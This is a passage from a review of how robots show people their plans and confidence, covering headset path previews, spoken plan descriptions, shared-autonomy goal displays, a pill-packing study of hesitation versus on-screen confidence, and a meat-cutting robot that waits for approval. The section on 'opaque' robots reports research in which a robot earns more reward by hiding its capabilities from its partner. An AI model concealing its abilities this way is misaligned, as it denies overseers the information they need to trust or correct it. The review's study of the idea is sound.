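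Eye tracking suggests why. Phone users spent 65% of their fixation time on the screen. Glasses users spent 35% on the small map in their view and another 28% on the graphics drawn over the room. Both groups spent about 30% on the physical surroundings. Qu and colleagues therefore recommend drawing graphics over the room sparingly.

Showing more of the robot's plan can hide more of the task area. In a pilot for *ReachVox* (2025), a cloud of semi-transparent future robot poses helped six people understand how much space an arm would occupy. But it also hid important parts of the task area, so the researchers left it out of their main study. For a robot reaching for a cup, showing the final grasp and a thin line for the path may be enough.

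A headset's narrow display area, which hampered people with the Lego blocks, can also cut off part of a displayed path. The headset itself can block some of the real world. The Magic Leap 2 glasses in the rescue task left a clear view of about 108 degrees, measured diagonally. Everyone in that study wore them, including the phone users, so the comparison doesn't show how much people would have noticed without a headset.

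### Describing the movement in words

Speech reaches a user who is looking elsewhere, and it doesn't block their view. *CoRI* (Wang, Küçüktabak and colleagues, 2025) describes software that turns a planned movement into spoken sentences. The software splits the path wherever the gripper opens or closes, contact begins or ends, or the robot pauses. It then draws each part on the camera image, and a vision-language model interprets the drawing without a description of the task. A second model writes one sentence for each part, including anything the user needs to do, such as taking a bite from the spoon.

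Sixteen people tried CoRI while robots fed them and simulated washing and shaving their arms. They compared it with silence and with a scripted phrase that named the body part the robot was moving towards. They rated CoRI significantly higher than either alternative for helping them predict the robot's next action and understand what it was going to do. Its largest advantages over the script were in communicating the robot's intention and telling people what they should do.

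Wang and colleagues also used a language model to estimate whether each sentence followed from a correct description of the plan. In the feeding task, CoRI averaged 0.95 out of 1, while the script averaged 0.69. This score penalises false statements but not omissions. Because it measures agreement with the plan, an accurate description of a bad plan would also score well.

The user would have to recognise a bad plan from the robot's words. They could notice if the robot named the wrong target, such as their forehead, but they couldn't tell from "your mouth" that it was aiming the spoon three centimetres too low. A drawing might reveal that error. The user also has little time to object. The robot finishes its first sentence before it moves, but it starts each later movement halfway through the sentence describing it. A four-second warning therefore gives the user two seconds, and the robot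 doesn't wait for a reply.

### When the drawing is in the wrong place

A user who compares a drawing with a real object sees the robot's error and the headset's error combined. If the headset draws everything two centimetres too far left, the user will see an error in a correct estimate of the cup's position and no error in an estimate that is two centimetres too far right. A user who moves a cube into the drawn gripper will also miss the real gripper by two centimetres.

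One participant in the cube experiment found a small offset distracting but got used to it. Getting used to offsets may be a bad habit, because a later one could be the robot's own mistake. *Opportunities and Limitations of Mixed Reality Holograms in Industrial Robotics* (2020) lists several causes of offsets, including poor tracking of the headset's position and models of the wrong size. With the first HoloLens, marker tracking also slowed the graphics from 60 to 40 frames per second, and the holograms became unstable during fast movements.

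Tracking can now be much more precise. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPocket*, measured an average position error of 2.8 millimetres for a phone that draws a robot's predicted path over the camera view. This error is negligible compared with a 10-centimetre mistake, but it could matter when threading a needle.

A simple way to check a headset's alignment is to have it draw something whose true position the user can see. The headset in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) displays a virtual copy of the robot arm that moves with the real one. If the researchers placed the copy directly over the arm, a user who saw a gap between the two would know the headset was misaligned.

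### When the plan changes after the preview

The system by Jiang and colleagues also shows that a preview can become outdated when a robot keeps replanning. It displays the gripper's path for the next 1.5 seconds, but the robot replaces its plan every half second. If the path looks wrong, the operator holds a trigger to take over, then releases it once the new path looks acceptable. Unlike the people holding the cube, the operator can both stop the robot and show it what to do.

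Suppose the operator needs 0.7 seconds to notice a bad movement in the preview and squeeze the trigger. The robot carries out only the first half second of each plan before it replans, so the operator can't react in time to a mistake in that part. They can react in time only to later movements, which the next plan may replace. As a result, they will sometimes stop the robot for a mistake it wasn't going to make, and sometimes a new plan will contain a mistake that is too close to stop.

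The researchers used the operators' corrections to retrain the robot. The average success rate on their tasks was 70.3% for one type of robot model, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger, an existing method in which people step in without a preview. For a second model, the rates were 76.9% and 57.8%. The new method also trains the robot to prefer the correction over the rejected plan, so the improvement can't be attributed to the preview alone. These figures measure success after retraining, not how many mistakes the operators prevented.

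When an action is irreversible, it is safer to find a bad plan before the robot moves. Fang and colleagues let users inspect a predicted path on a phone and record a better one without a robot present. With *ERUPT* (2025), a toolkit for planning robot movements in a headset, the user watches a virtual arm follow the whole path and then sends the same path to the real arm.

If the robot must follow the previewed plan exactly, the preview stays accurate, but the robot can't respond when someone moves the cup it is reaching for. A reasonable compromise is to let it make small adjustments and require a new preview for larger ones. The limit should depend on how much damage an adjustment could do. A two-centimetre change may be harmless when the robot is reaching for a cup, but far too large when it is cutting along a line the user approved.

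## An assistive arm that shows which object it thinks the user wants

A preview lets the user judge the robot's plan before the robot carries it out, but a person using an assistive arm, such as one attached to a wheelchair, often steers it with a joystick while it moves. This is hard because a joystick controls only a few of the arm's directions at a time. In shared autonomy, the robot infers which object the user is steering towards and adds its own movement towards that object. If it infers the wrong object, it pulls the arm off course.

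In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) tested four displays that show users which object the robot thinks they want. They kept the control software the same throughout so they could measure the displays' effect.

### How the arm blends two commands

At each moment, the arm's movement is

*u* = (1 − α) × *u*_h + α × *u*_r

where *u*_h is the user's command, *u*_r is the robot's command towards the object it has inferred, and α is the robot's share of the control. This share rises with the robot's confidence. The controller comes from *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2025), which limits α to 0.8 so that the user always keeps some control.

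To infer the object, the controller gives each one a score:

score = 0.3 × agreement + 0.7 × e^(−distance)

Agreement is 1 if the user pushes the joystick straight towards the object, 0 if they push at a right angle to it, and −1 if they push directly away. The robot measures distance from the gripper and moves towards the object with the highest score.

Suppose the user wants the blue cup, which is 60 centimetres straight ahead of the gripper. The red cup is 10 centimetres from the gripper, 60 degrees to the left. The user pushes straight ahead. Distances in the formula are in metres.

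| Cup | Agreement | e^(−distance) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Blue | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.68 |

The robot infers that the user wants the red cup because it is so close. If α is 0.6, the arm heads about 37 degrees to the left of where the user is pushing. If the user keeps pushing straight ahead and α stays the same, the gripper drifts about 4 centimetres to the left before the blue cup's score overtakes the red one's. By then the gripper is less than 5 centimetres from the red cup and might knock it over.

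A user who could see that the robot had chosen the red cup could correct it sooner. Steering 30 degrees to the right lowers the red cup's score to 0.63 and the blue cup's to 0.64, so the robot immediately switches to the blue cup. The user then has to keep steering that way for about 3 centimetres. The formula uses only the current push and position, so the robot switches back to the red cup if the user steers straight again too early.

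The blending applies only to the arm's movement. The user decides when to open and close the gripper, so the robot can pull the arm to the wrong cup but can't pick the cup up without the user.

### When the wanted object isn't a candidate

In the cup example, the robot eventually finds the right goal because the blue cup is one of its candidates. In the 2025 experiment by Belsare and colleagues, eighteen people had to grasp an object that stood behind two others, but one version of the arm had only the two front objects as candidates.

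That version kept pulling the gripper back towards the front objects, and nobody preferred it. One participant said it was "stuck in an infinite loop". People rated their frustration with it at 5.28 out of 7, compared with 2.11 for a version that used a camera to find all the objects and 1.61 for the joystick without assistance.

A display could have helped these people understand the problem, since it would have marked the front objects and never the one they wanted. But the arm would still have pulled, so users would also need a way to add the missing object or switch the assistance off.

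### One guess or the full belief

The 2026 study compared "sparse" displays, which give only the robot's top guess, with "rich" ones, which also give its confidence in other candidates. The visual displays appeared on a tablet showing the table from above, and the spoken ones played through headphones.

| Display | What the user sees or hears |
|---|---|
| Sparse visual | A box around the top guess |
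| Rich visual | A box around every candidate, with its name and confidence score, coloured from red (low) to green (high) |
| Sparse spoken | The name of the top guess whenever it changes |
| Rich spoken | The name and confidence of every candidate above 40% |

Once the user has grasped an object, the displays give the same kind of information about where the robot expects them to put it.

The rich spoken display conveys only part of the robot's belief, because it names only objects that the robot rates above 40%. Belsare and colleagues chose this threshold after a pilot study to keep the speech short. If the percentages add up to 100, the display can name at most two objects. A robot that gave three objects 33% each would name none of them, although this is when the user most needs to know that it is unsure.

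### Better agreement with every display

Each of the 25 participants tried six versions of the arm: the joystick alone, blended control without a display, and blended control with each of the four displays. In the shelving task, they put bottles on the top shelf and mustard on the bottom one. In the sorting task, six objects cluttered the table, and participants had to put a pasta box, a plastic bottle and a metal can into separate recycling bins, in that order.

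All four displays significantly increased the proportion of time that the robot's inferred goal matched the user's real goal, and significantly reduced the number of times the inferred goal changed. Both results held in both tasks, and the displays did not differ significantly from one another on either measure.

Showing the top guess was therefore enough to improve coordination. This makes sense because users know which object they want. A single box shows them whether the robot has identified the same one, and they can steer differently if it hasn't. The evidence that the other confidence scores add nothing is weaker, because a study of 25 people could have missed a modest benefit, and the visual displays did reduce goal changes somewhat more than the spoken ones.

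Belsare and colleagues treat each change of inferred goal as a stand-in for a correction by the user. They reason that the software and the scene stayed the same, so any difference between displays must come from how people steered. But the robot can change its goal without a correction, as in the cup example, where it switches from red to blue while the user pushes steadily in one direction. The user can also steer against the arm for some time without changing its goal, which this measure would miss. An arm that had the wrong goal throughout would get a perfect score of zero changes. The measure of agreement would reveal that failure, so the two results are more convincing together.

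Agreement is an average over time, which is reasonable when a wrong guess only moves the arm a few centimetres the wrong way, but less suitable for irreversible actions. An arm could have the right cup as its goal 95% of the time and still have the wrong one when it tips the paint into the sink. The paper doesn't report how often people grasped or placed the wrong object, or how long the tasks took, so it is unclear whether better agreement led to fewer mistakes or faster work.

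### Trust and preferences

The displays had less consistent effects on trust. The only significant increase came from the sparse visual display in the sorting task, where the average rating rose from 4.56 without a display to 5.52 on a seven-point scale. In the shelving task, the same display raised trust from 4.40 to 5.28, but the increase was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

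The researchers conclude that the effect on trust depends on the task. But the two increases are almost the same size (0.96 and 0.88), so the evidence of a difference between tasks is weak for this display. The ratings also don't show whether people trusted the arm more when it was right than when it was wrong.

In a questionnaire after both tasks, participants said they understood the robot's plan better and trusted the robot more with visual displays than with speech. The study measured understanding only through these self-ratings. Participants also chose their favourite version for each task.

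| Favourite version | Shelving | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick alone | 4% | 8% |
| Blended control, no display | 8% | 4% |
| Sparse spoken | 12% | 16% |
| Rich spoken | 0% | 8% |
| Sparse visual | 24% | 48% |
| Rich visual | 52% | 16% |

Support for the rich visual display fell from 13 people in the shelving task to 4 in the sorting task. The paper reports no direct test of this change, but it is unlikely to be chance. In the least favourable case, where all 13 people abandoned the display and 4 others switched to it, a simple paired test still gives a *p*-value of about .049.

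Clutter is the most obvious explanation. With six objects on the table, the rich display covers the picture with boxes, names and changing numbers. One participant liked the confidence numbers while shelving but "did not even look at the labels or the numbers" while sorting. Practice may also have contributed. The researchers randomised the order of the displays within each task, but they don't say whether they randomised the order of the tasks. If shelving came first, people may have needed fewer explanations when sorting.

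A robot is more likely to confuse objects on a cluttered table, so showing the alternatives is most useful there, even though that is also where people least want to see them. A display could normally show one box and add a second only when another object has nearly the same score.

Spoken confidence scores were unpopular in both tasks. Users can ignore numbers on a tablet until they need them, but speech keeps going while they are trying to steer. But some people liked the sparse spoken version because they could keep their eyes on the arm.

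### Who took part and what they could lose

The participants came from a university campus and were 28 years old on average. The paper doesn't report that any of them had a motor impairment, and it leaves testing with such users to future work. A person with a tremor may give the robot less consistent joystick commands, which would make its guesses worse and a display more useful. They may also find it harder to correct the robot after seeing a wrong guess. *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (2024) evaluated shared control with people who have limited upper-limb mobility, so such tests are possible.

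Participants also knew which version they were using. Someone who expects a display to help may give it a higher trust rating and steer more carefully when it is on. This could bias the ratings and, to a lesser extent, the measurements of the robot's goal.

A mistake in either task was easy to undo. If a participant put the can in the plastic bin, somebody could take it out again. The study therefore supports the collaboration part of Tsai and colleagues' claim but doesn't test costly or irreversible actions.

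### Letting go of the joystick

A user can agree with the robot about the goal and still not trust it to get there. In *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control*, Brooks and Szafir (2020) measured this trust by recording how much of each successful grasp took place without the user touching the controls. All 27 participants wore headsets. One group saw no graphics about the robot's intentions, another saw a sphere around the object the robot inferred they wanted, and a third saw both the sphere and the gripper's planned path.

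| Headset graphics | Time without user input | Predictability (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 2.22 |
| Goal | 38.8% | 2.26 |
| Goal and path | 58.2% | 3.15 |

Showing only the goal did not significantly improve either measure, while adding the path improved both, which limits the conclusion that showing the top guess is enough. Users need to know which cup the arm is heading for so they can correct it, but before they let go of the joystick they also need to know that it won't hit the kettle on the way. The groups were small, though, so showing the goal alone may have had a modest benefit that the study did not detect.

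Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues found in *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (2024) that people gave less input when a screen showed the robot's estimate of which object they wanted, expressed in percentages. In an online study with 25 people and an in-person study with 10, participants were more willing to let the robot continue when they had this information.

Hoegerman and colleagues argue that a robot with such a display should interpret the joystick differently. A user who lets go might be resting or confused if there is no display, but if the display shows a 90% probability that they want the fork, letting go suggests that they do. The researchers therefore changed the robot's model of the user so that steering seems less worthwhile to the user when the robot already has the right goal. In a further study, this combination of display and learning worked better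 than either alone. Belsare and colleagues kept the controller fixed, which isolated the effect of the display but gave up this possible improvement.

Treating a released joystick as agreement is risky before an irreversible action. The user may have let go because their hand was tired or someone came to the door. The robot can reasonably keep moving towards the cup after the user lets go, but it should wait for an explicit yes before emptying it.

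A display also can't inform users while they are looking elsewhere. Mullen, Mosier and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback*, had ten people steer an arm while playing a computer game on a screen that faced another way. A headset showed paths to the robot's likely goals, and a wristband squeezed and vibrated when those goals required different movements. People spent less time steering with both devices than with either alone. The headset alone did not significantly reduce steering time compared with an ordinary screen.

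Two studies of headset graphics for robotic wheelchairs had mixed results. Zolotas, Elsdon and Demiris (2018), in *Head-Mounted Augmented Reality for Explainable Robotic Wheelchair Assistance*, had 16 able-bodied participants drive the same route four times. The group without graphics finished faster every time, possibly because the headset's narrow view cut off graphics on the floor. The wheelchair corrected the driver's steering to avoid obstacles but did not infer a destination, so its graphics, unlike a box around a cup, did not show a guess about the user's goal. Zolotas and Demiris (2020), in *Towards explainable shared control using augmented reality*, reported that a headset display helped drivers recover faster when the wheelchair didn't behave as they expected.

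### When a robot does better by hiding what it can do

Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023), in *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, show that a robot can sometimes achieve more by withholding information from its partner. They model a person and a robot that move at the same time and share a reward. The robot is either "capable" or "confused", and the person can find out which only by watching how it moves.

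In the simplest example, the person and the robot move together along a line. A block at position 0 is worth 1 point and a block at position 2 is worth 2 points. At each step, the person can move the pair 0.2 in either direction or stay still, and the robot adds a movement of 0.1. A capable robot can move either way, but a confused one can move only towards the nearer block, at 0. The pair starts at 0.6 and has five steps, and the person initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot is capable.

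The far block is 1.4 away. A person and a capable robot cover 0.3 per step if they both move towards it, so they need all five steps. Someone who could recognise the robot's type from its first move could try for the far block and still have time to turn back. The person in the model learns more gradually, so the best plan is for both types of robot to head for the near block immediately, which earns 1 point but reveals nothing about what the robot can do. Sagheb and colleagues call this behaviour "opaque".

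In the simulations, opaque behaviour was the best choice more often when the interaction was short or the person learned slowly. A robot has to use moves to reveal its type, and this is worthwhile only if the person learns from them early enough to act on the information.

They then tested the idea with 43 people. Thirty shared control of a simulated car online, with three moves per trial, and earned significantly higher rewards overall with the opaque robot. The other 13 took turns with a real arm to build six-block towers. They identified the transparent arm's type 75% of the time and the opaque arm's type 48% of the time, about the same as guessing, but still earned higher rewards with the opaque arm. Neither group clearly preferred one kind of robot.

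The scoring in the tower task helps explain this result. The pair gained 0.5 points for choosing the same block and lost 0.5 for choosing different ones, while each taller block added 0.1. The difference between a match and a mismatch was therefore 1 point, as much as ten taller blocks added. The opaque arm chose the same blocks whatever its type, which hid its abilities but made its next move easier to predict. The displays in the study by Belsare and colleagues also help people predict the robot's next move, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

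The argument for hiding information also depends on the robot communicating through its movements. If a screen showed the person the robot's type before the first step, the pair would earn 2 points if the robot was capable and 1 if it was confused. With a 20% chance that the robot is capable, the average would be 1.2 points, compared with 1 for the opaque plan. The screen raises the average because it uses none of the five steps.

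*Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistive arm that exaggerates its path so that the user can tell which of two nearby objects it has inferred they want. In a simulation with 20 people, the researchers paused each trial halfway and asked which goal the robot had inferred. Participants were right 54% of the time with ordinary movement, and 96% and 99% of the time with two levels of exaggeration. In a test of a real arm with 15 people, exaggeration reduced joystick effort by 27% but made the task take 12% longer.

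Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the arm is confident about the wrong object. In that case, an exaggerated movement would carry the arm further off course, whereas a box around the wrong cup on a tablet would not move it. A display still takes time to read and can distract people from steering, as the rich spoken one did. For a very short task, a display could therefore hinder the user more than it helps, so the result from Sagheb and colleagues still applies, though less strongly.

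A short interaction is not in itself a reason for a robot to stay silent before a single irreversible action. In the model, the pair runs out of steps, but here the paint will still be there in ten seconds, so the arm can hold the cup upright over the sink while the user checks which cup it is.

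## A pill-packing robot that shows its confidence on a screen or by hesitating

People using the assistive arm could spot a wrong guess because they knew which object they wanted. Users can't do this when the robot is uncertain about something only it can sense, such as whether the pills in a closed box are defective. But they can use the robot's confidence to decide whether to act on its judgement.

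In *Robot-Assisted Decision-Making* (2024), Schömbs, Pareek and colleagues had 36 people work with a robot arm at a mock packing station. The researchers told them that a factory mishap might have made some pills defective. For each package, the robot assessed a box of pills, signalled how confident it was that the box was sound, and packed it. The participant then added a box already known to be good, closed the package and put it on a pile for shipment or a pile for further testing.

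Shipping is hard to undo because a patient may swallow the pills before anyone recalls them. A package sent for testing can still go out the next day. The experiment only simulated shipping, and no package left the lab.

### A grid of icons or a slower arm

Half the participants saw the robot's confidence on a phone clipped to the end of its arm. The phone displayed 100 small pill-box icons, with one white icon for each percentage point of confidence and the rest dark grey. This kind of display, called an icon array, is commonly used to show health risks. The researchers left out written numbers so that people would respond to the picture alone.

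For the other half, the arm itself was the display. It hovered over the box before picking it up and then carried it to the package, and it took longer over both when its confidence was low. If *c* is the confidence as a fraction, then

hovering time = 6 × (1 − *c*) seconds

travel time = 10 − 5 × *c* seconds.

| Confidence | White icons | Hovering | Travel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 19 | 4.86 s | 9.05 s | 13.91 s |
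| 90% | 90 | 0.60 s | 5.50 s | 6.10 s |
| 95% | 95 | 0.30 s | 5.25 s | 5.55 s |
| 100% | 100 | 0 s | 5.00 s | 5.00 s |

The difference between 5 seconds and 14 is easy to see. But someone who wants to ship boxes at 95% confidence and test those at 90% has to notice a difference of about half a second, spread over two movements. On the phone, the same difference appears as five dark icons versus ten.

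The timing rule also treats a low chance that the box is sound as uncertainty. A robot that gives a box a 19% chance of being sound is 81% sure that it is defective. The robot is less uncertain than it would be at 50%, but it hesitates for longer. This does no harm here, because both boxes should go for testing. It would matter if users could destroy defective boxes, because they couldn't tell from a slow arm whether the robot had judged the box defective or was unsure.

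### How hesitation became a signal

Researchers first made robots hesitate to settle whether the person or the robot goes first. Moon, Parker and colleagues (2011), in *Did you see it hesitate?*, recorded people's arms as they reached out and drew back, with and without hesitating, and reproduced the movements on a robot arm. They showed recordings to 86 people, and the answers indicated that observers can recognise hesitation in a robot. Moon, Hashmi and colleagues (2021), in *Design of Hesitation Gestures for Nonverbal Human-Robot Negotiation of Conflicts*, then built software to generate these movements when a person and a robot want the same object. In their experiment, hesitating worked better than simply stopping.

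Hough and Schlangen (2017), in *It's Not What You Do, It's How You Do It*, used hesitation to show a degree of confidence instead. Their robot moved puzzle pieces on spoken request and sometimes misheard a word or confused green with blue. It moved faster when more confident and hovered for 3 × (1 − confidence) seconds before acting. Schömbs and colleagues doubled the maximum hovering time because their robot arm was larger.

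Eleven people watched videos of the puzzle robot and of a version that always moved at full speed and waited 1.5 seconds. Their ratings of the robot's confidence correlated with its internal confidence at 0.73 when its timing varied and at 0.40 when it didn't. They only watched, so the result doesn't show whether someone giving the instructions would notice the same cues.

Hovering also gave the speaker time to object. At 20% confidence the puzzle robot waited 2.4 seconds, long enough to say "no", but at 95% it waited only 0.15 seconds. A robot that is confident and wrong leaves the user almost no time to stop it. Before an irreversible action, the minimum wait should depend on how much harm a mistake could do, however confident the robot is.

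More recent work uses a wider range of movements. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (Bector, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes an arm's motion by how far it commits to the goal and how much of its movement is for checking. A confident arm goes straight to the object, while a curious one approaches but keeps looking around. A hesitant arm wavers between approaching and withdrawing, and a fearful one retreats while still watching.

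In a video study, viewers' most common answer for each movement was the state the researchers intended it to show. Such movements might help users tell whether a robot is still inspecting a pill box or has judged it unsafe. But the study measured whether people recognised the states, not whether they made better decisions.

### How well people could read the arm

Before the main experiment, Schömbs and colleagues had 60 people watch videos online and classify the robot's confidence as low, high or 100%. Viewers were right 79% of the time when the robot showed its confidence with an icon array and 67% of the time when it both hovered and slowed down.

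Almost everyone who watched the arm recognised low confidence. When the true answer was high or 100%, they were right only about 52% of the time, roughly what they would score by ruling out "low" and guessing between the other two. People who saw the icon array did better at the top of the scale, with 77% correct. Participants in the main experiment had some help because they first saw a video of the robot at 100% confidence.

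### How many packages people shipped

Each participant packed three batches of ten packages, and the researchers varied the order of the batches. In one batch, the robot was 100% confident about every box. Its confidence was 90% to 99% in the high-confidence batch and 15% to 25% in the low-confidence batch, except for the fourth and seventh boxes in each, which had a value from the other batch's range.

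People who watched the arm hesitate shipped an average of 7.0 out of ten packages, significantly more than the 4.7 shipped by people who used the screen. In the 100% batch, 12 of the 18 people in the hesitation group shipped all ten packages, compared with 7 of the 18 in the screen group. The paper reports no test of this second difference, which could easily be due to chance (*p* ≈ .18 on Fisher's exact test).

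Someone who shipped every box with at least 90% confidence would have sent out ten, eight and two packages from the three batches, an average of 6.7. The hesitation group's average was close to this, while the screen group was clearly more cautious.

Whether caution was right depends on how decisions are scored. The researchers counted shipping as correct only if the robot showed 100% confidence, and testing as correct otherwise. By that standard, the hesitation group did better in the 100% batch but not over the whole experiment. Shipping was correct for only ten of the 30 decisions, and the hesitation group shipped about 21 times, so each person made at least 11 wrong decisions on average. The reported averages imply that people in the screen group made no more than about 11.

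The researchers drew the confidence values at random from each range rather than basing them on real defects, so nobody can check which group would have let more bad pills through. Participants also lost nothing by testing a box. The researchers counted testing a box at 100% confidence as an error, but it would have protected the participant if the robot had been wrong.

### What people thought the average was

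After each batch, participants estimated the robot's average confidence. The two exceptional boxes pull the averages in the high and low batches towards the middle, so the table uses approximate averages that include them.

| Batch | Average shown | Screen group's estimate | Hesitation group's estimate | Packages shipped (both groups) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | about 35% | 48% | 54% | 1.9 |
| High | about 80% | 73% | 80% | 7.2 |
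| 100% | 100% | 76% | 88% | 8.4 |

As Schömbs and colleagues point out, both groups' averages put the batches in the right order. But several estimates were far off. The screen group's estimates for the high and 100% batches were only 3 points apart, when the true gap was about 20. The hesitation group's estimates for both batches were more accurate, which is odd because video viewers had found hesitation harder to read.

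The wording of the question may be the cause. The researchers asked for the robot's average "uncertainty" but treated the answers as confidence. Someone who took the question literally would have answered 0% for a fully confident robot. If three of the 18 screen users did so and the others answered about 91%, the average would be 76% and the standard deviation about 35 points, matching the figures in the paper. Other patterns of answers could produce the same figures, but the estimates are weak evidence that either display is easier to read.

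### Personal risk thresholds

Most people in the screen group said they shipped a package only if the robot's confidence was above some limit, usually between 90% and 95%. People in the hesitation group didn't mention limits. They described the robot as either confident or not, and its timing showed them little more than that.

By the rule in the first section, a limit of 95% makes sense if shipping a defective box is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary test, and a limit of 90% makes sense if it is ten times as bad. Both ratios seem low for medicine. If the robot's confidence were calibrated, eight boxes at 95% would include at least one defective box about a third of the time. One participant thought that even confidence above 90% was too low and added, "I wouldn't give these pills to my children".

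Schömbs and colleagues compare these limits with an earlier study of a gluten scanner, which users trusted, on average, once its confidence reached about 75%. People apparently demand more confidence when they think a mistake is worse, as they should under the cost rule, but the two studies differ in many ways besides the stakes.

But participants also changed their limits for poor reasons. One began shipping boxes at 90% confidence after seeing others at around 20%, because 90% looked good by comparison. Another planned to test every box below 100% but gave up, unsure whether a real robot could ever reach 100%. A factory could avoid this by setting the limit itself and marking it on the screen, so workers would see at once whether a box falls below it.

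### Ten boxes in a row at 100%

Several screen users became suspicious when every box scored 100%. One said the robot "seemed too confident", and another thought something had gone wrong with it. In this batch, six of the 18 people in the screen group changed their minds about at least one package, while nobody in the hesitation group did. Schömbs and colleagues interpret the changes as a sign of more careful thought, but they could equally show confusion.

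The suspicion was reasonable. Suppose a worker thinks there is a 1% chance that the display is stuck at 100%, and that a working robot would show 100% for half of all boxes. A stuck display would show 100% for every box in a batch of ten, while a working one would do so in about one batch in 1,000. After the tenth box, the chance that the display is stuck rises from 1% to about 91%. The worker should be less suspicious if the boxes came from a production run that the mishap didn't affect, since 100% might be the correct reading for all of them.

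Few people in the hesitation group reacted this way, probably because the arm moves normally when it is fully confident. But one person noticed that the arm never paused and concluded that it wasn't working properly.

Schömbs and colleagues suggest that a robot that repeatedly reports 100% confidence should show this through movement instead of on a screen. This would probably persuade people to ship more packages, but it would also make a stuck sensor harder to notice. Before a step like shipping medicine, it seems better to keep the screen and give workers a way to check its readings. For example, the factory could mix in a few boxes it knows are defective and show workers whether the robot caught them.

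### Trust, transparency and handing over the decision

Participants' overall trust in the robot didn't differ significantly between the displays or between the confidence levels. The researchers conclude that conveying uncertainty does not affect trust, a stronger claim than their evidence supports. With 36 participants, they could have missed a modest effect. Every participant also had a confidence display, so the experiment can't show how much people would have trusted a robot that gave no sign of its confidence, or what they would have shipped.

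The study measured transparency by asking people whether they understood how the robot worked. On a four-point scale, ratings were significantly lower for the low-confidence batch (1.54) than for the high-confidence batch (1.83), but the effect was small. Both displays averaged 1.68.

These questions are about how the robot works, which neither display explains. A person could understand "19 out of 100" and still not know how the robot inspects a closed box. Some screen users asked for this information, and one wanted "an explanation for what it is checking for and how". Low confidence may make the missing explanation more noticeable, because a user who sees 19% wonders what the robot has found.

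Several participants were willing to leave the decision to the robot. One wrote, "I gave up my decision making capability to the robot's confidence". Another assumed that a robot with no confidence in a box wouldn't have packed it, but the robot packed every box. Packing a box therefore looked like approval even when the display showed low confidence. A robot that set doubtful boxes aside would avoid these conflicting signals.

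*Who Should I Believe?* (2025) describes a similar tendency at home. When a family healthcare robot contradicted a person's memory, participants were more likely to side with the robot, and they trusted it too much whether its communication was low or high in transparency. Letting people make the final decision is a weak safeguard if they follow whatever the robot has indicated.

### Does displayed confidence improve decisions?

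Most research from 2025 and 2026 on this question concerns software advisers, not robots, and has mostly found that displayed confidence changes what people do. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who saw an adviser's confidence agreed with it more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer care, found that low confidence reduced agreement with the system and lengthened diagnosis. Low confidence also reduced trust, unlike in the pill experiment.

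*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) is an exception. When people answered questions with AI teammates, the confidence shown did not strongly predict whether they switched, but explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. This supports telling pill packers what the robot has checked, as some of them wanted.

Whether the changes are improvements depends on calibration. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, had 184 people answer 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right half the time and was labelled as high, medium or low confidence. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when right advice was labelled high confidence and wrong advice low, but by only 2 points when the labels were reversed.

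The misleading labels caused two kinds of error. People often accepted wrong advice labeled high-confidence, and those who had started with a wrong answer usually kept it when the right advice was labeled low-confidence. At the packing station, the equivalent errors would be shipping defective pills and testing good ones, but the pill experiment had no true outcomes to check people's decisions against.

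In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), warning users about bad calibration helped them notice that the AI's confidence was unreliable, but they then relied on the AI too little and their decisions didn't improve. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) adds a correction to a calibrated model, based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh risks. The correction improved people's decisions, so even accurate percentages may need to be adjusted for how people respond to them.

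*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) offers the closest parallel to a hesitating robot. An AI partner placed puzzle pieces out of the user's sight and reported what it had done, and 210 people judged from recorded exchanges whether it had chosen the right piece. With the AI's usual messages, people accepted 78% of the wrong placements. The researchers then added a precise description of each piece and an expression of doubt to placements they knew to be wrong. With these changes, people accepted 36% of the wrong placements and still accepted 74% of the correct ones.

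A working system has to estimate which of its placements are wrong. When Poelitz and colleagues used the model's own uncertainty to decide where to attach the doubts, the doubts could do more harm than good. Given one wrong placement and one right one, the model was more uncertain about the wrong one only about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. If a packing robot's sensor were that poor, the robot would pause at sound boxes almost as often as at defective ones, and workers who had learned to read the pauses would ship the wrong packages.

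## Cutting robots that show the planned cut for approval

A worker at the pill-packing station could send a doubtful box for testing and still ship it the next day, but nobody can put the lean meat back on a pork chop that a robot has trimmed too deeply. The best time to catch that mistake is before the robot cuts.

In *Safe and Transparent Robots for Human-in-the-Loop Meat Processing*, Parekh, Grothoff and colleagues (2025) describe a robot that shows a worker its planned cut and waits for approval. The robot also turns a light red when it is unsure whether a cut succeeded, but it can judge this only after making the cut.

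### From photograph to cut

The robot is an industrial arm holding an electric carving knife. The worker puts a piece of meat in front of it, and a camera on the arm photographs the meat. Software uses colour to distinguish meat from fat, then plans the knife's path, which follows the boundary between the two when trimming a chop and evenly spaced parallel lines when slicing a loin.

A screen shows the path on top of the photograph. The path is a chain of points joined by straight lines, and the worker can drag, add or remove points. The robot starts only when the worker presses the approval button, and it follows the edited path. The worker can also reject the plan, but editing is more useful because the same software makes the next plan and could easily repeat a mistake, such as taking lean meat for fat because of a shadow.

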